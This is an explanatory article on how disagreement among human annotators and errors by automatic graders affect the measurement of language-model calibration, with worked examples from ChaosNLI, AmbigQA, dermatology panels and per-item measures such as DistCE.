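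The alternative is to keep every label. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (2024) describes how Justice Connect, an Australian charity, showed each request for legal help to about five lawyers, who could each pick one or more of 32 areas of law. Competent lawyers may well choose differently because legal interpretation varies between specialists, as MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026) notes of a similar collection. Keeping every label preserves this variation along with any mistakes.

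| Procedure | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label | The size of the majority and all minority readings |
| Discussion to agreement | One agreed label, sometimes with a reason | The independent labels and the distance between them |
| Expert's ruling | One expert's label | Whether other experts would agree |
| Full label distribution | The share of reviewers behind each label | Each reviewer's reasons and private doubts, unless the project records them too |

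### Recording several answers or a probability

Reviewers can also record when a question is ambiguous. In AmbigQA, Min and colleagues asked workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question and to reword the question to fit each one. For example, Meredith and Derek marry informally in season 5 of *Grey's Anatomy* and legally in season 7, so the question of which season they get married in has two answers. For the development and test questions, two workers wrote lists of answers independently, and a third checked and combined them unless the lists matched exactly.

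Two workers' lists often differed. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of each list that also appears in the other, was 60.8 out of 100. The checked lists were more reliable, scoring 89.0 against lists by Min and colleagues on a sample of 50. Only one worker wrote the list for each training question, and no one checked it. Reviewers found several answers to 47% of the training questions, 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. Min and colleagues think single workers missed some readings, though the test set also contains harder questions.

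AmbigQA's labels treat all the listed answers as equally plausible, so a tester using them won't mark "season 5" wrong just because the answer key has "season 7". The labels don't show how many people asking the question would mean each wedding.

Chen and colleagues collected a probability instead of a label for 61,597 sentence pairs in Uncertain NLI. Workers saw five pairs at a time, each with a slider, and set each value in light of the other four. The slider had 10,000 steps, spaced more finely near 0% and 100%, because people are more sensitive to small differences there. Workers put the chance that a celebrating wrestler is undefeated at 50%, although the original label for that pair was "contradicted".

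Averaging the ratings also loses information, because two workers who answer 30% and 70% produce the same reference answer as two who both answer 50%. According to *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023), a third worker rated a pair only if the first two differed by 20% or more. The paper criticises the ratings because those for "neither" pairs cover the whole scale. This is weak evidence of a fault, because "neither" pairs include both likely and unlikely events.

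To repeat the measurement, Chen and colleagues collected three new ratings per pair from workers who had not seen it before. The mean squared difference from the original averages was 0.0759, or a typical difference of about 28 percentage points. A model they trained on the ratings came equally close to the original averages, at 0.0751. The reference probability for a single pair is therefore rough, and a model that differs from it by 20 points may be no further off than a second group of people would be.

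### When the reviewers are experts

Expertise doesn't remove disagreement. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. One case had six lists. Three put haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, alone or tied in first place. Two put melanoma, a dangerous cancer, alone or tied in first place. Two others began with pyogenic granuloma and angiokeratoma. (One dermatologist ranked haemangioma and melanoma equal first, along with a skin tag.)

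Earlier work on these data combined the lists by giving each condition a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. If tied conditions share a rank, the totals for the two leading conditions are:

$$\text{haemangioma: } \tfrac12 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.50 \qquad \text{melanoma: } \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac12 = 3.33$$

The reference answer is therefore haemangioma, by a small margin, even though five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed haemangioma. A different weighting could easily reverse the result.

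Stutz and colleagues instead treat the lists as noisy evidence. They use a statistical model to draw many sets of condition probabilities that are consistent with the dermatologists' lists, and count how often each condition is the most probable. They score a classifier by how often its suggestions include the most probable condition. For this case, one classifier suggested haemangioma and two kinds of mole, and included the most probable condition in 70% of the draws. Another suggested haemangioma, melanoma and a mole, and included it in all of the draws. Both classifiers would be marked correct if haemangioma were the only reference answer.

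Across the test set, the top condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases, and a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between draws. These results depend on a setting for how much the tester trusts the dermatologists. With a second statistical model, the first classifier's 70% fell to 52%. The method also can't show whether dermatologists disagree because some of them made mistakes or because the photograph doesn't show enough.

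Larger panels make the reference answer somewhat more consistent. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), the source of the data, two individual dermatologists agreed on the leading diagnosis 58% of the time, and two panels of three agreed 71% of the time. Replacing one panel with another would still have changed the reference answer in almost three in ten cases.

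Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, show how strongly measured accuracy depends on agreement among reviewers. On cases from clinics, the model's top three suggestions included the reference diagnosis 82% of the time when a panel of three agreed unanimously, and 63% when all three differed. The figures for individual dermatologists were 92% and 62%. The drop probably reflects both harder cases and less reliable reference answers, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures how much each contributes.

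### How much a few reviewers can show

Suppose 60% of all suitable reviewers would say that a complaint is about billing, and a project asks five of them. The vote goes the other way if at most two say yes:

$$P(\text{majority says no}) = 0.4^5 + 5(0.6)(0.4^4) + 10(0.6^2)(0.4^3) \approx 0.32$$

So the majority label will be wrong about 32% of the time, meaning that it differs from the view of most reviewers. The share of yes answers is even less reliable than the vote. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is 22 percentage points for five reviewers and 5 points for 100. The table shows how quickly the risk of a wrong majority label falls with a larger panel or a clearer item. Ties are broken at random.

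| Reviewers | "No" wins if 60% would say yes | "No" wins if 75% would say yes | "No" wins if 90% would say yes | Standard error of the 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 16% | 3% | 28 points |
| 5 | 32% | 10% | 1% | 22 points |
| 25 | 15% | 0.3% | almost never | 10 points |
| 100 | 2% | almost never | almost never | 5 points |

Five reviewers are usually enough to find the majority label on a clear item, but too few to measure how clear it is. Even if all five say yes, the share of all potential reviewers who would say yes could easily be 75%, since at that share five randomly chosen reviewers would all say yes 24% of the time.

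ChaosNLI confirms the problem on real items. Nie and colleagues had 100 reviewers re-label pairs on which only three of the original five reviewers had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% of those from the other. A second group of 100 people labelled a random sample of items. For the first source, their majority label matched the first 100 reviewers' majority label 94% of the time and the original five's only 78% of the time. For the other source, the figures were 86% and 66%.

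Not all of these changes are due to small panels, because the instructions and the reviewers also changed. The stress on "definitely" may explain the change on the headphones item, but it can't explain the change on another item. In that one, someone sees Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that Adrin was preparing to fire. Three of the original five reviewers chose "neither", but 94 of the new 100 chose "implied".

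The standard errors above also assume that reviewers' labels on different items are independent. In practice, one person labels many items, and a habit such as reading ambiguous complaints as billing problems affects all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for such habits raised the best number of reviewers per item from 40 to 100 for one data set and from 9 to 20 for another. These numbers are for detecting a difference between two systems, so they are not a rule for calibration tests, but they are much larger than the three to five reviewers that many projects use.

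### Separating mistakes from legitimate disagreement

A larger panel gives a more precise label distribution, but it doesn't separate mistakes from legitimate readings. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them by having people review the reasons for each label. Four people labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI, with more than one label allowed per item, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four reviewed all 1,933 pairs of labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason.

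In one item, the premise is that a group made little effort to convert local people, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One reviewer marked this as both "implied" and "contradicted". In the second round, all four reviewers, including that one, rejected the reason for "implied", so that label is an error.

Another item shows that the result depends on who judges. The premise says that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One reviewer chose "contradicted" because the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents. That reviewer later rejected this reason, but two of the other three accepted it. The label is an error under Weber-Genzel and colleagues' rule, but it would have been a legitimate reading if the other reviewers had decided.

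The four reviewers originally gave the 500 items 878 different labels, or 1.76 per item. They later judged 129 (15%) of their own labels to be errors. If a label instead counts as an error unless at least two of the other three reviewers accepted a reason for it, 236 (27%) were errors. Removing the labels and reasons that reviewers rejected in their own work raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so much of the disagreement persisted.

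A reviewer may abandon a defensible reading after seeing that three others disagree, and one who has misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake in the second round. The 15% also comes from items chosen because people disagreed on them, so the rate for ordinary items is probably lower. Still, most data sets don't show how consistent each person is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that the second round makes it possible to assess this directly, along with how much people differ from each other.

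Counting how many people chose a label is a worse way to find errors than checking the reasons given for it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI reviewers had chosen them, and measured how well this put the errors first. The average precision was 32.5, compared with 14.7 for a random order and 46.5 for a ranking by how many approvals the reasons got from the other reviewers. They conclude that a few trained reviewers can find errors better than a large crowd. But the comparison somewhat favours the trained reviewers, because the same four people also defined which labels were errors.

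### How wrong marks distort calibration

If the reference answer is wrong, a correct model answer gets marked as wrong, or the reverse. Suppose this flips a fraction e of all the right/wrong marks, regardless of the model's confidence, and the model's true accuracy at some confidence level is p. Right answers that keep their mark contribute p(1 − e) to the measured accuracy, and wrong answers that gain a "right" mark contribute (1 − p)e:

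$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p)$$

With 5% of the marks flipped, a perfectly calibrated model would appear as follows.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 4.5 points overconfident |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 3 points overconfident |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 1 point overconfident |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 2 points underconfident |

Wrong marks pull every measured accuracy towards 50%, and the effect is largest for the most confident answers. This is a serious problem for strong models, which give most of their answers with high confidence. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer at 95% confidence and 5% of the marks are wrong, its measured ECE will be about 0.045 instead of zero.

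A larger test makes the error look more certain. With 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, the false gap of 4.5 points is almost five times its standard error. Simulating the noise floor doesn't help, because it assumes that all the marks are correct.

An error rate of around 5% is realistic for language judgements. The label changes that Nie and colleagues found among contested items amount to 3.8% and 5.1% of the full data sets, even assuming that no other labels would change. But these errors are concentrated on contested items, where a well-calibrated model should be less confident. Label errors would then reduce its measured accuracy less than the table shows for answers at 95% confidence, and more for answers at 70%.

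If the tester knows e, they can reverse the formula to get p = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). For example, a measured accuracy of 0.905 with e = 0.05 gives p = 0.95. Usually e is unknown, and a grader may reject right answers more often than it accepts wrong ones.

### Errors of automatic graders

Few projects can afford to have people mark thousands of answers, so most use a program to grade them. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 relied on automatic graders. Only 14 of those had checked the grader against human marks. The most common grader was another language model, which 26 papers used. Other graders compared the wording of the answer with a reference.

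Ilia and Aziz then tested how a grader's mistakes affect a comparison of confidence methods. They had four small open models answer 100 trivia questions and 200 questions from AmbigQA, half of which were ambiguous. A person marked each answer. They also marked the answers with several automatic graders, including exact matching, word-overlap measures and GPT-5.4 mini. They measured confidence in seven ways, including a number written by the model, P(True) and semantic entropy, and ranked these methods by AUROC, once with the human marks and once with each grader's marks.

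A grader can make two kinds of error. A false positive accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. If either kind is equally likely at every confidence level, the damage is predictable. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are right. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a-b)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

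With a = 0.95 and b = 0.15, a true AUROC of 0.92 would fall to 0.84 and one of 0.69 to 0.65. The best method's AUROC falls the most, but the ranking of methods stays the same.

The ranking often changed in the experiments. The table shows two cases on the trivia questions. Ilia and Aziz called a grader good if its F1 score against the human marks was above 0.7 and bad if it was below 0.3. The figures are averages over each group.

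| Model and confidence method | AUROC and rank with human marks | With good graders | With bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, written number | 0.92, 1st | 0.81, rank 2.3 | 0.73, rank 4.4 |
| Llama 8B, agreement with samples | 0.69, 7th | 0.62, rank 6.8 | 0.68, rank 5.8 |
| Qwen 7B, agreement with samples | 0.82, 1st | 0.74, rank 1.5 | 0.71, rank 6.3 |
| Qwen 7B, entropy of whole answers | 0.67, 7th | 0.62, rank 6.0 | 0.96, rank 1.3 |

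With bad graders, the worst confidence method for Qwen 7B looked almost perfect and the best looked nearly the worst. Random marking errors cannot cause this reversal, so the graders' errors must have been related to the model's confidence. Answer length is one possible link, which Ilia and Aziz cite from earlier work. A grader that measures word overlap may reject a correct answer because it is long, and a confidence method based on the probability of the whole string also gives long answers low values, so the method seems to predict errors when it is predicting length.

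Choosing a grader with a high F1 score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even graders with similar scores between 0.8 and 0.9 varied considerably in how closely their rankings matched the human one. The study had only 100 answers for each combination of model and question set, and its models were small, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. It also tested error ranking rather than calibration, though the same mechanism would affect both. A grader that wrongly rejects mainly high-confidence answers will make a model look more overconfident than one that makes the same number of errors at random.

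### Correcting a grader with a human-checked sample

Human marks on a small sample can show how often the grader is wrong and in which direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the grader with two figures. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is p, the share of answers that the grader marks right is

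$$r = q_1\,p + (1-q_0)(1-p)$$

and solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

If both kinds of error have the same rate e, this reduces to the marking-error formula above.

Suppose a test has 2,500 answers and people check a random 200. They find 140 right and 60 wrong. The grader accepted 133 of the right ones and rejected 54 of the wrong ones, so q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.90. The model gave 500 of its answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and the grader marked 86.5% of those right. The model looks overconfident by 3.5 points, but the corrected accuracy is

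$$p = \frac{0.865 + 0.90 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.765}{0.85} = 0.90$$

so there is no sign of overconfidence. The corrected figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points, which includes the uncertainty about q₁ and q₀. The 40 or so answers in this group that people checked would give a standard error of about 4.7 points on their own. The grader's marks are therefore still useful, even though they are biased.

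That gain depends on using all 200 checked answers to estimate the grader's error rates for one confidence group, which is valid only if the rates are the same in every group. Ilia and Aziz's results are a reason to doubt that they are. A tester can compare q₁ and q₀ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and collect more human marks where they differ. Ilia and Aziz found that a fairly small number of human marks was enough to tell good graders from bad ones in their tests. They recommend repeating the check for each new task, model and set of confidence methods.

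*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about a similar problem when a tester uses one checked sample to correct the scores of several models. Suppose two models are both right 90% of the time, and the grader rejects 90% of wrong answers from each. It accepts 97% of the first model's right answers but only 90% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer ones. A tester who corrects both scores using the average of these two acceptance rates, 93.5%, will get accuracies of 94% and 86%, even though the models are equally accurate. The paper therefore advises testers to justify using a shared sample, to report its size and the grader's error rates, and to give confidence intervals and state which sources of uncertainty they cover.

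The correction also becomes unstable if the grader is poor. It divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which magnifies any error in the share of answers marked right. The error grows only slightly when the divisor is 0.85, but fivefold when it is 0.2. If the divisor is zero, the grader's marks contain no information about which answers are right, and no correction is possible.

Even a perfect correction can only recover the marks the human checkers would have given. Two people marked Llama 8B's answers for Ilia and Aziz, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.88 on the trivia questions but 0.75 on the ambiguous ones. For the ambiguous questions, the estimates of q₁ and q₀ would depend partly on which of the two people checked the sample.

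## What calibration means when reviewers disagree

When careful people choose different labels for the same sentence, a larger panel measures the split more precisely but doesn't remove it. In one ChaosNLI item, the premise is "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the hypothesis is "The woman is sewing." Of the 100 reviewers, 35 chose "implied", 34 chose "contradicted" and 31 chose "neither", so "implied" is the most common label by one vote. If a model gives "implied" a probability of 35%, a calibration test has to treat that figure either as an accurate estimate of how often people choose that label or as low confidence in the right answer.

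### The case against scoring by majority label

The usual test treats disagreement among reviewers as a lack of confidence, and Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is a mistake. They start by requiring that a model count as perfectly calibrated if it exactly predicts the label distribution of every item. This requirement is hard to reject, but the expected calibration error (ECE) violates it when the majority label is the reference answer.

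Suppose reviewers split 60/30/10 on every item in a test. One model reports this split, so it chooses the majority label with 60% confidence. Another chooses the same label with 100% confidence. The tester can score both models against the majority label or against the label of one reviewer drawn at random for each item.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy by majority label | ECE by majority label | Accuracy by random reviewer | ECE by random reviewer |
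|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 60/30/10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Always says 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

By majority label, both models are always right, so the exact model looks underconfident by 40 points and the certain one looks perfect. A random reviewer agrees with either model only 60% of the time, which reverses the verdicts. (On a test of 1,000 items, chance alone would give the exact model an ECE of about 0.01 rather than 0.)

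The reference answer causes the problem, so a different score wouldn't solve it. The certain model also has the lower log loss when the majority label is the reference, at 0 compared with 0.51 for the exact model. When the reference is a randomly chosen reviewer's label, the exact model's log loss is 0.90 and the certain model's is infinite.

If a model reports the exact distribution of reviewers' labels, its ECE measured against the majority label equals 1 minus the average share of reviewers who chose that label. Its ECE therefore rises as reviewers disagree more. To lower it, a developer would have to make the model overstate how much reviewers agree.

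Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* with an artificial data set that has two groups of clear items and one group on which labels split 70/30. They trained a small network and then adjusted its temperature, both on majority labels. The adjustment lowered the ECE against majority labels from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised the ECE against randomly drawn labels from 0.063 to 0.096. In the 70/30 group, the majority label was always the same, so the adjustment pushed confidence up.

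The harm was less clear on real data. When Tao, Luo and colleagues adjusted two language models on ChaosNLI's majority labels, the ECE against random reviewers fell from 0.278 to 0.106 for one and from 0.360 to 0.116 for the other. Both models were initially so overconfident that even adjusting them to the wrong target improved their calibration, though less than fitting the temperature to the label distributions would have.

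Scoring against a random reviewer also has a weakness, because it still pools items. Suppose 80% of reviewers choose the top label on half the items, and 40% choose it on the other half. A model that always picks the top label with 60% confidence would have an ECE of 0, even though its confidence is 20 points off on every item.

### Measures for single items

Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model with the reviewers one item at a time. Their strictest measure, the distribution calibration error (DistCE), looks at how often people chose each label:

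$$\mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\bigl|f_c(x) - \bar\pi_c(x)\bigr|$$

Here f_c(x) is the model's probability for label c on item x, and π̄_c(x) is the share of reviewers who chose that label. The result, also called the total variation distance, ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

The entropy calibration error (EntCE) compares only how spread out the two distributions are:

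$$\mathrm{EntCE}(x) = H\bigl(f(x)\bigr) - H\bigl(\bar\pi(x)\bigr)$$

A negative value means that the model is more decided than the reviewers. The ranking score (RankCS) is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the reviewers:

$$\mathrm{RankCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[\,\text{order of } f(x_n) = \text{order of } \bar\pi(x_n)\,\bigr]$$

The bracket is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they don't. The table shows the measures for four possible predictions for an item where reviewers split 60/30/10.

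| Model's probabilities | DistCE | EntCE | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 90/7/3 | 0.30 | −0.51 | yes |
| 50/20/30 | 0.20 | +0.13 | no |
| 10/30/60 | 0.50 | 0 | no |

The last prediction favours the label that reviewers chose least, but EntCE can't detect this error because the prediction has exactly the right amount of doubt. RankCS can't detect that the 90/7/3 prediction is overconfident.

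DistCE needs many labels per item. On an item with a true split of 60/30/10, a model that reports that split would have an average DistCE of about 0.05 against 100 reviewers and 0.23 against five, because small samples of reviewers rarely split exactly 60/30/10. With one reviewer per item, it would average 0.54, which is worse than the 0.40 for a model that always gives 100% to the most common label. DistCE is therefore a proper scoring rule, as Baan and colleagues call it, only if the reviewers' shares are close to the true ones. The Brier score and log loss don't have this problem, since reporting the true split gives the best average score even with a single randomly chosen reviewer per item.

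### The ChaosNLI experiment

Baan and colleagues tested the argument on real disagreement. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify sentence pairs and ran it on the roughly 1,500 ChaosNLI pairs from one source. They compared it with the same model after temperature scaling and with an "oracle" whose output for each pair is the distribution of the 100 reviewers' labels.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature 2 | Oracle |
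|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE by majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Its ECE of 0.25 means that the majority label had an average share of 75%. The oracle's zeros are less informative because it copies the labels used as the reference. Compared with labels from a new group of 100 people, it would have a small positive DistCE.

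The more useful finding is that temperature scaling cut the ECE by almost four-fifths but barely changed the average DistCE, even though Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test items themselves, which shows the method at its best. Scaling left fewer very large errors, but also fewer items on which the model matched the reviewers almost exactly. Average EntCE rose from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from too little uncertainty, on average, to too much. A single temperature lowers confidence on every item, including clear ones. In one such item, all 100 reviewers agreed that a man running a marathon and talking to a friend implies that there is a man running.

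To estimate what a realistic model could achieve, Baan and colleagues twice drew 20 of the 100 labels for each pair and treated the resulting shares as predictions. They then compared the distributions of DistCE values across pairs using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The divergence between the two human samples was 0.004, whereas the divergence between RoBERTa and the first sample was 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after. The comparison favors the human samples because their 20 labels were also among the 100 used for scoring, but that overlap is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

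### Two readings of the same probability

A model's 60% can mean that its answer has a 60% chance of being right, or that 60% of people would choose that answer. In 2024 Baan and colleagues set out the two readings as separate conditions. For the chance of being right, the condition is the usual definition of calibration, which a tester checks over all the items with the same confidence. For the share of people, it is

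$$P(Y = k \mid X = x) = f_k(x) \quad \text{for every label } k$$

where Y is the label a randomly chosen person would give. This has to hold for each item x separately.

Researchers often explain calibration in words that fit both conditions. For example, they may say that an event given a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. The event could be the model's answer being right or a reviewer choosing a particular label.

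Someone deciding whether to check a model's answer needs the probability that it is wrong, while a moderator may want the share of readers who would find a comment hateful. One set of probabilities can't give both. If a model predicts with certainty that readers will split 60/30/10 across three labels, it should give the top label 60% as the share of people who will choose it, but almost 100% as the probability that a large panel's majority will choose it. A model with no information about how people read the text might also put 60% on one label, and a user who sees only that number can't tell which model produced it.

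Baan and colleagues therefore recommend a separate output for each quantity. The model's ordinary probabilities would predict the label distribution, and another component would predict the model's errors from those probabilities and features of the text. Alternatively, a developer could train several versions of a model and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance. Standard training doesn't reliably provide either output. It usually uses a single label per item, which leaves out disagreement between people, and it produces one set of probabilities with no estimate of how far off they may be.

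Separate outputs would still be hard to test. Nobody knows how many labels are enough to estimate a label distribution, and careless reviewers distort the estimate. An overall split can also hide distinct groups. If half the reviewers belong to a community that always reads a phrase as an insult and half to one that never does, the 50/50 split describes neither community. Even if a model's stated chance of being right is calibrated over many answers, it may mean little for any one of them. Baan and colleagues also knew of no study that had checked whether people place more trust in models with better calibration scores.

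### When the majority label is the right target

The argument against majority labels assumes that people disagree because the item supports several answers. Often someone has simply made a mistake. Suppose three reviewers check whether a complaint mentions a refund, half of all complaints do, and each reviewer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If two say yes and one says no, the chance that the complaint mentions a refund is

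$$\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.1}{0.9^2 \times 0.1 + 0.1^2 \times 0.9} = 0.90$$

A model that reports the vote share of 67% as its confidence would be badly underconfident, because the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three reviewers are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time here. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes the same point about majorities of three when error rates are low and errors are independent.

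*Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticises Baan and colleagues' 2022 paper for treating vote shares as correct probabilities by definition, although the majority is right more often than its vote share suggests when mistakes are independent. The objection is sound for questions with a factual answer, but it doesn't apply to the loom item, where more votes would only confirm the split. When there is a factual answer, a tester can check whether vote shares are calibrated. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that a 60% share is calibrated only if, among all questions with the same split of votes, the leading option is correct 60% of the time.

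A project can also decide that its task has one right answer per item. Baan and colleagues cite a distinction by Röttger and others between data sets whose reviewers describe their own beliefs and data sets whose reviewers all apply one prescribed belief. If a company's rule is that every complaint about a failed payout goes to the billing team, a reviewer who sends one elsewhere has broken it, and it makes sense to calibrate the model against the rule.

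Even without such a rule, a decision may need a single answer. A complaint has to go to one team, and if the company defines the right team as the one a panel would choose, the model should predict the panel's choice. Its confidence should then depend on the size of the panel. If 60% of all suitable reviewers would say "billing" and the rest would say "not billing", the model should be 60% confident that "billing" will match one reviewer's answer, 68% for the majority of five, and 98% for the majority of 100. Confidence calibrated to five-person majorities will therefore be too low for a hundred-person panel, even with the same model and items.

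Majority labels are a poor target when several answers are acceptable and the project records only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) studies this problem in choosing a language model to grade other models' outputs. The usual method combines several people's ratings of each item into one "gold" rating and picks the grader that agrees best with those gold ratings. Guerdan and colleagues found that the grader chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several correct ratings. They attribute part of the problem to how people are asked for ratings, since a form that accepts only one answer can't record that a reviewer found two acceptable.

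A calibration figure needs a stated target. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence with four targets: the model's own label when it repeats the task, its label under a different task design, one person's label, and the majority label. The paper names the target for every ECE and warns that a low ECE doesn't show that the target is correct.

### How closely language models match people

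*Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) was an early test on a task with no wrong answers. For each of 2,687 openings of English passages, about 40 people had supplied a next word. Ilia and Aziz compared the distribution of those words with the distribution of words that language models produced, using total variation distance, as in DistCE. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42 on average, mostly because each half had only about 20 people. The distance from the human distribution was 0.61 for BLOOM, 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.76 for ChatGPT, the only chat-tuned model of the three. GPT-2's distance was largest where the text allowed many plausible next words.

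GPT-2 had an excellent ECE of 0.02 when scored against the word that actually came next in the passage, compared with 0.14 for the human responses. Ilia and Aziz conclude that ECE is unreliable for this task. But the original word works much like the label of one randomly drawn reviewer, so the low ECE is a real result about GPT-2's average confidence, though it doesn't show whether the model has the right distribution for any particular passage. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also found mixed results for Pythia, a family of open models. The best model's probabilities correlated well with how often people gave each word, but every model had major deficiencies in how much probability it assigned to people's answers.

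Researchers later asked chat models directly about disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) used five data sets on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They gave models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters the original labelling guidelines and told them to consider how people might disagree. They compared two ways of getting a prediction from the same model. The first was to have the model estimate the share of people who would choose a label. The second was to have it predict the most likely label ten times and use how often it chose each label as the predicted share.

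Stated shares were closer than repeated answers to the human shares in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items where a third to a half of reviewers chose the minority label. Repeated answers were better at finding the majority label. They can do this and still match the human shares poorly, because a model that identifies the majority label every time will give ten identical answers even if reviewers are almost evenly divided.

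Reasoning had mixed effects. Some models are trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to reason at length before answering. On the contested items, these models beat comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons, and longer reasoning didn't help. But asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and V3, a related chat model, gave different answers. In 85% of them, R1's response relied on everyone applying the guidelines in the same way, while V3's took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer is a plausible cause, but 40 cases from two models are too few to establish it.

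On contested items, the language models did worse on average than a model that always answered 50%. All these items have a share between one third and two thirds, so that model would be off by at most 17 points. Averaged over model sizes, the language models were off by 19 to 29 points, depending on the data set and prompt. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models weren't told that the items had been selected for disagreement. But errors this large mean that they often predicted clear agreement where there was none.

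Ni and colleagues also note that a model better calibrated against the majority label doesn't necessarily predict reviewers' disagreement better, as with the model that always gives 100% confidence.

Models that learn from many people's labels tend to do better. In Ni and colleagues' tests, a small model trained on thousands of items with several labels each was off by 9 points on contested chatbot preferences, while the best language model was off by 18. But on contested hate speech, the small model was off by 25 points and the best language model by 17. Falk and Lapesa trained versions of RoBERTa to recognise moral values in text. The version trained on label distributions matched human variation better than the one trained on majority votes, and it also beat Flan-T5, a language model that writes its answers. Retraining may not be necessary, because *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) recovered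 most of the label distribution for the severity of cyberbullying by adjusting the model's probabilities after training.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest organised comparison, a competition on learning from disagreement. Fifteen teams predicted label distributions on up to four data sets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. Reviewers could disagree extremely. For example, four reviewers rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5, and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4.

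For ratings on a scale, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Predicting 4 when everyone said 5 therefore gives a smaller error than predicting −5. For irony and inference, they added up the differences between the predicted and actual shares for each label. The baseline predicted the most common distribution in the training data for every item.

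| Data set | Best result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (scale of 1 to 6) | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Irony (yes or no) | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase (scale of −5 to 5) | 0.98 | 3.23 |
| Inference (three labels) | 0.23 | 0.60 |

In the irony task, the winning system missed the share of people who saw irony by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline. Much of the winning system's error may come from the small panels, since each item had only about five labels. On an item that 30% of all readers would find ironic, even a correct prediction of 30% would miss the share among five reviewers by 17 points on average.

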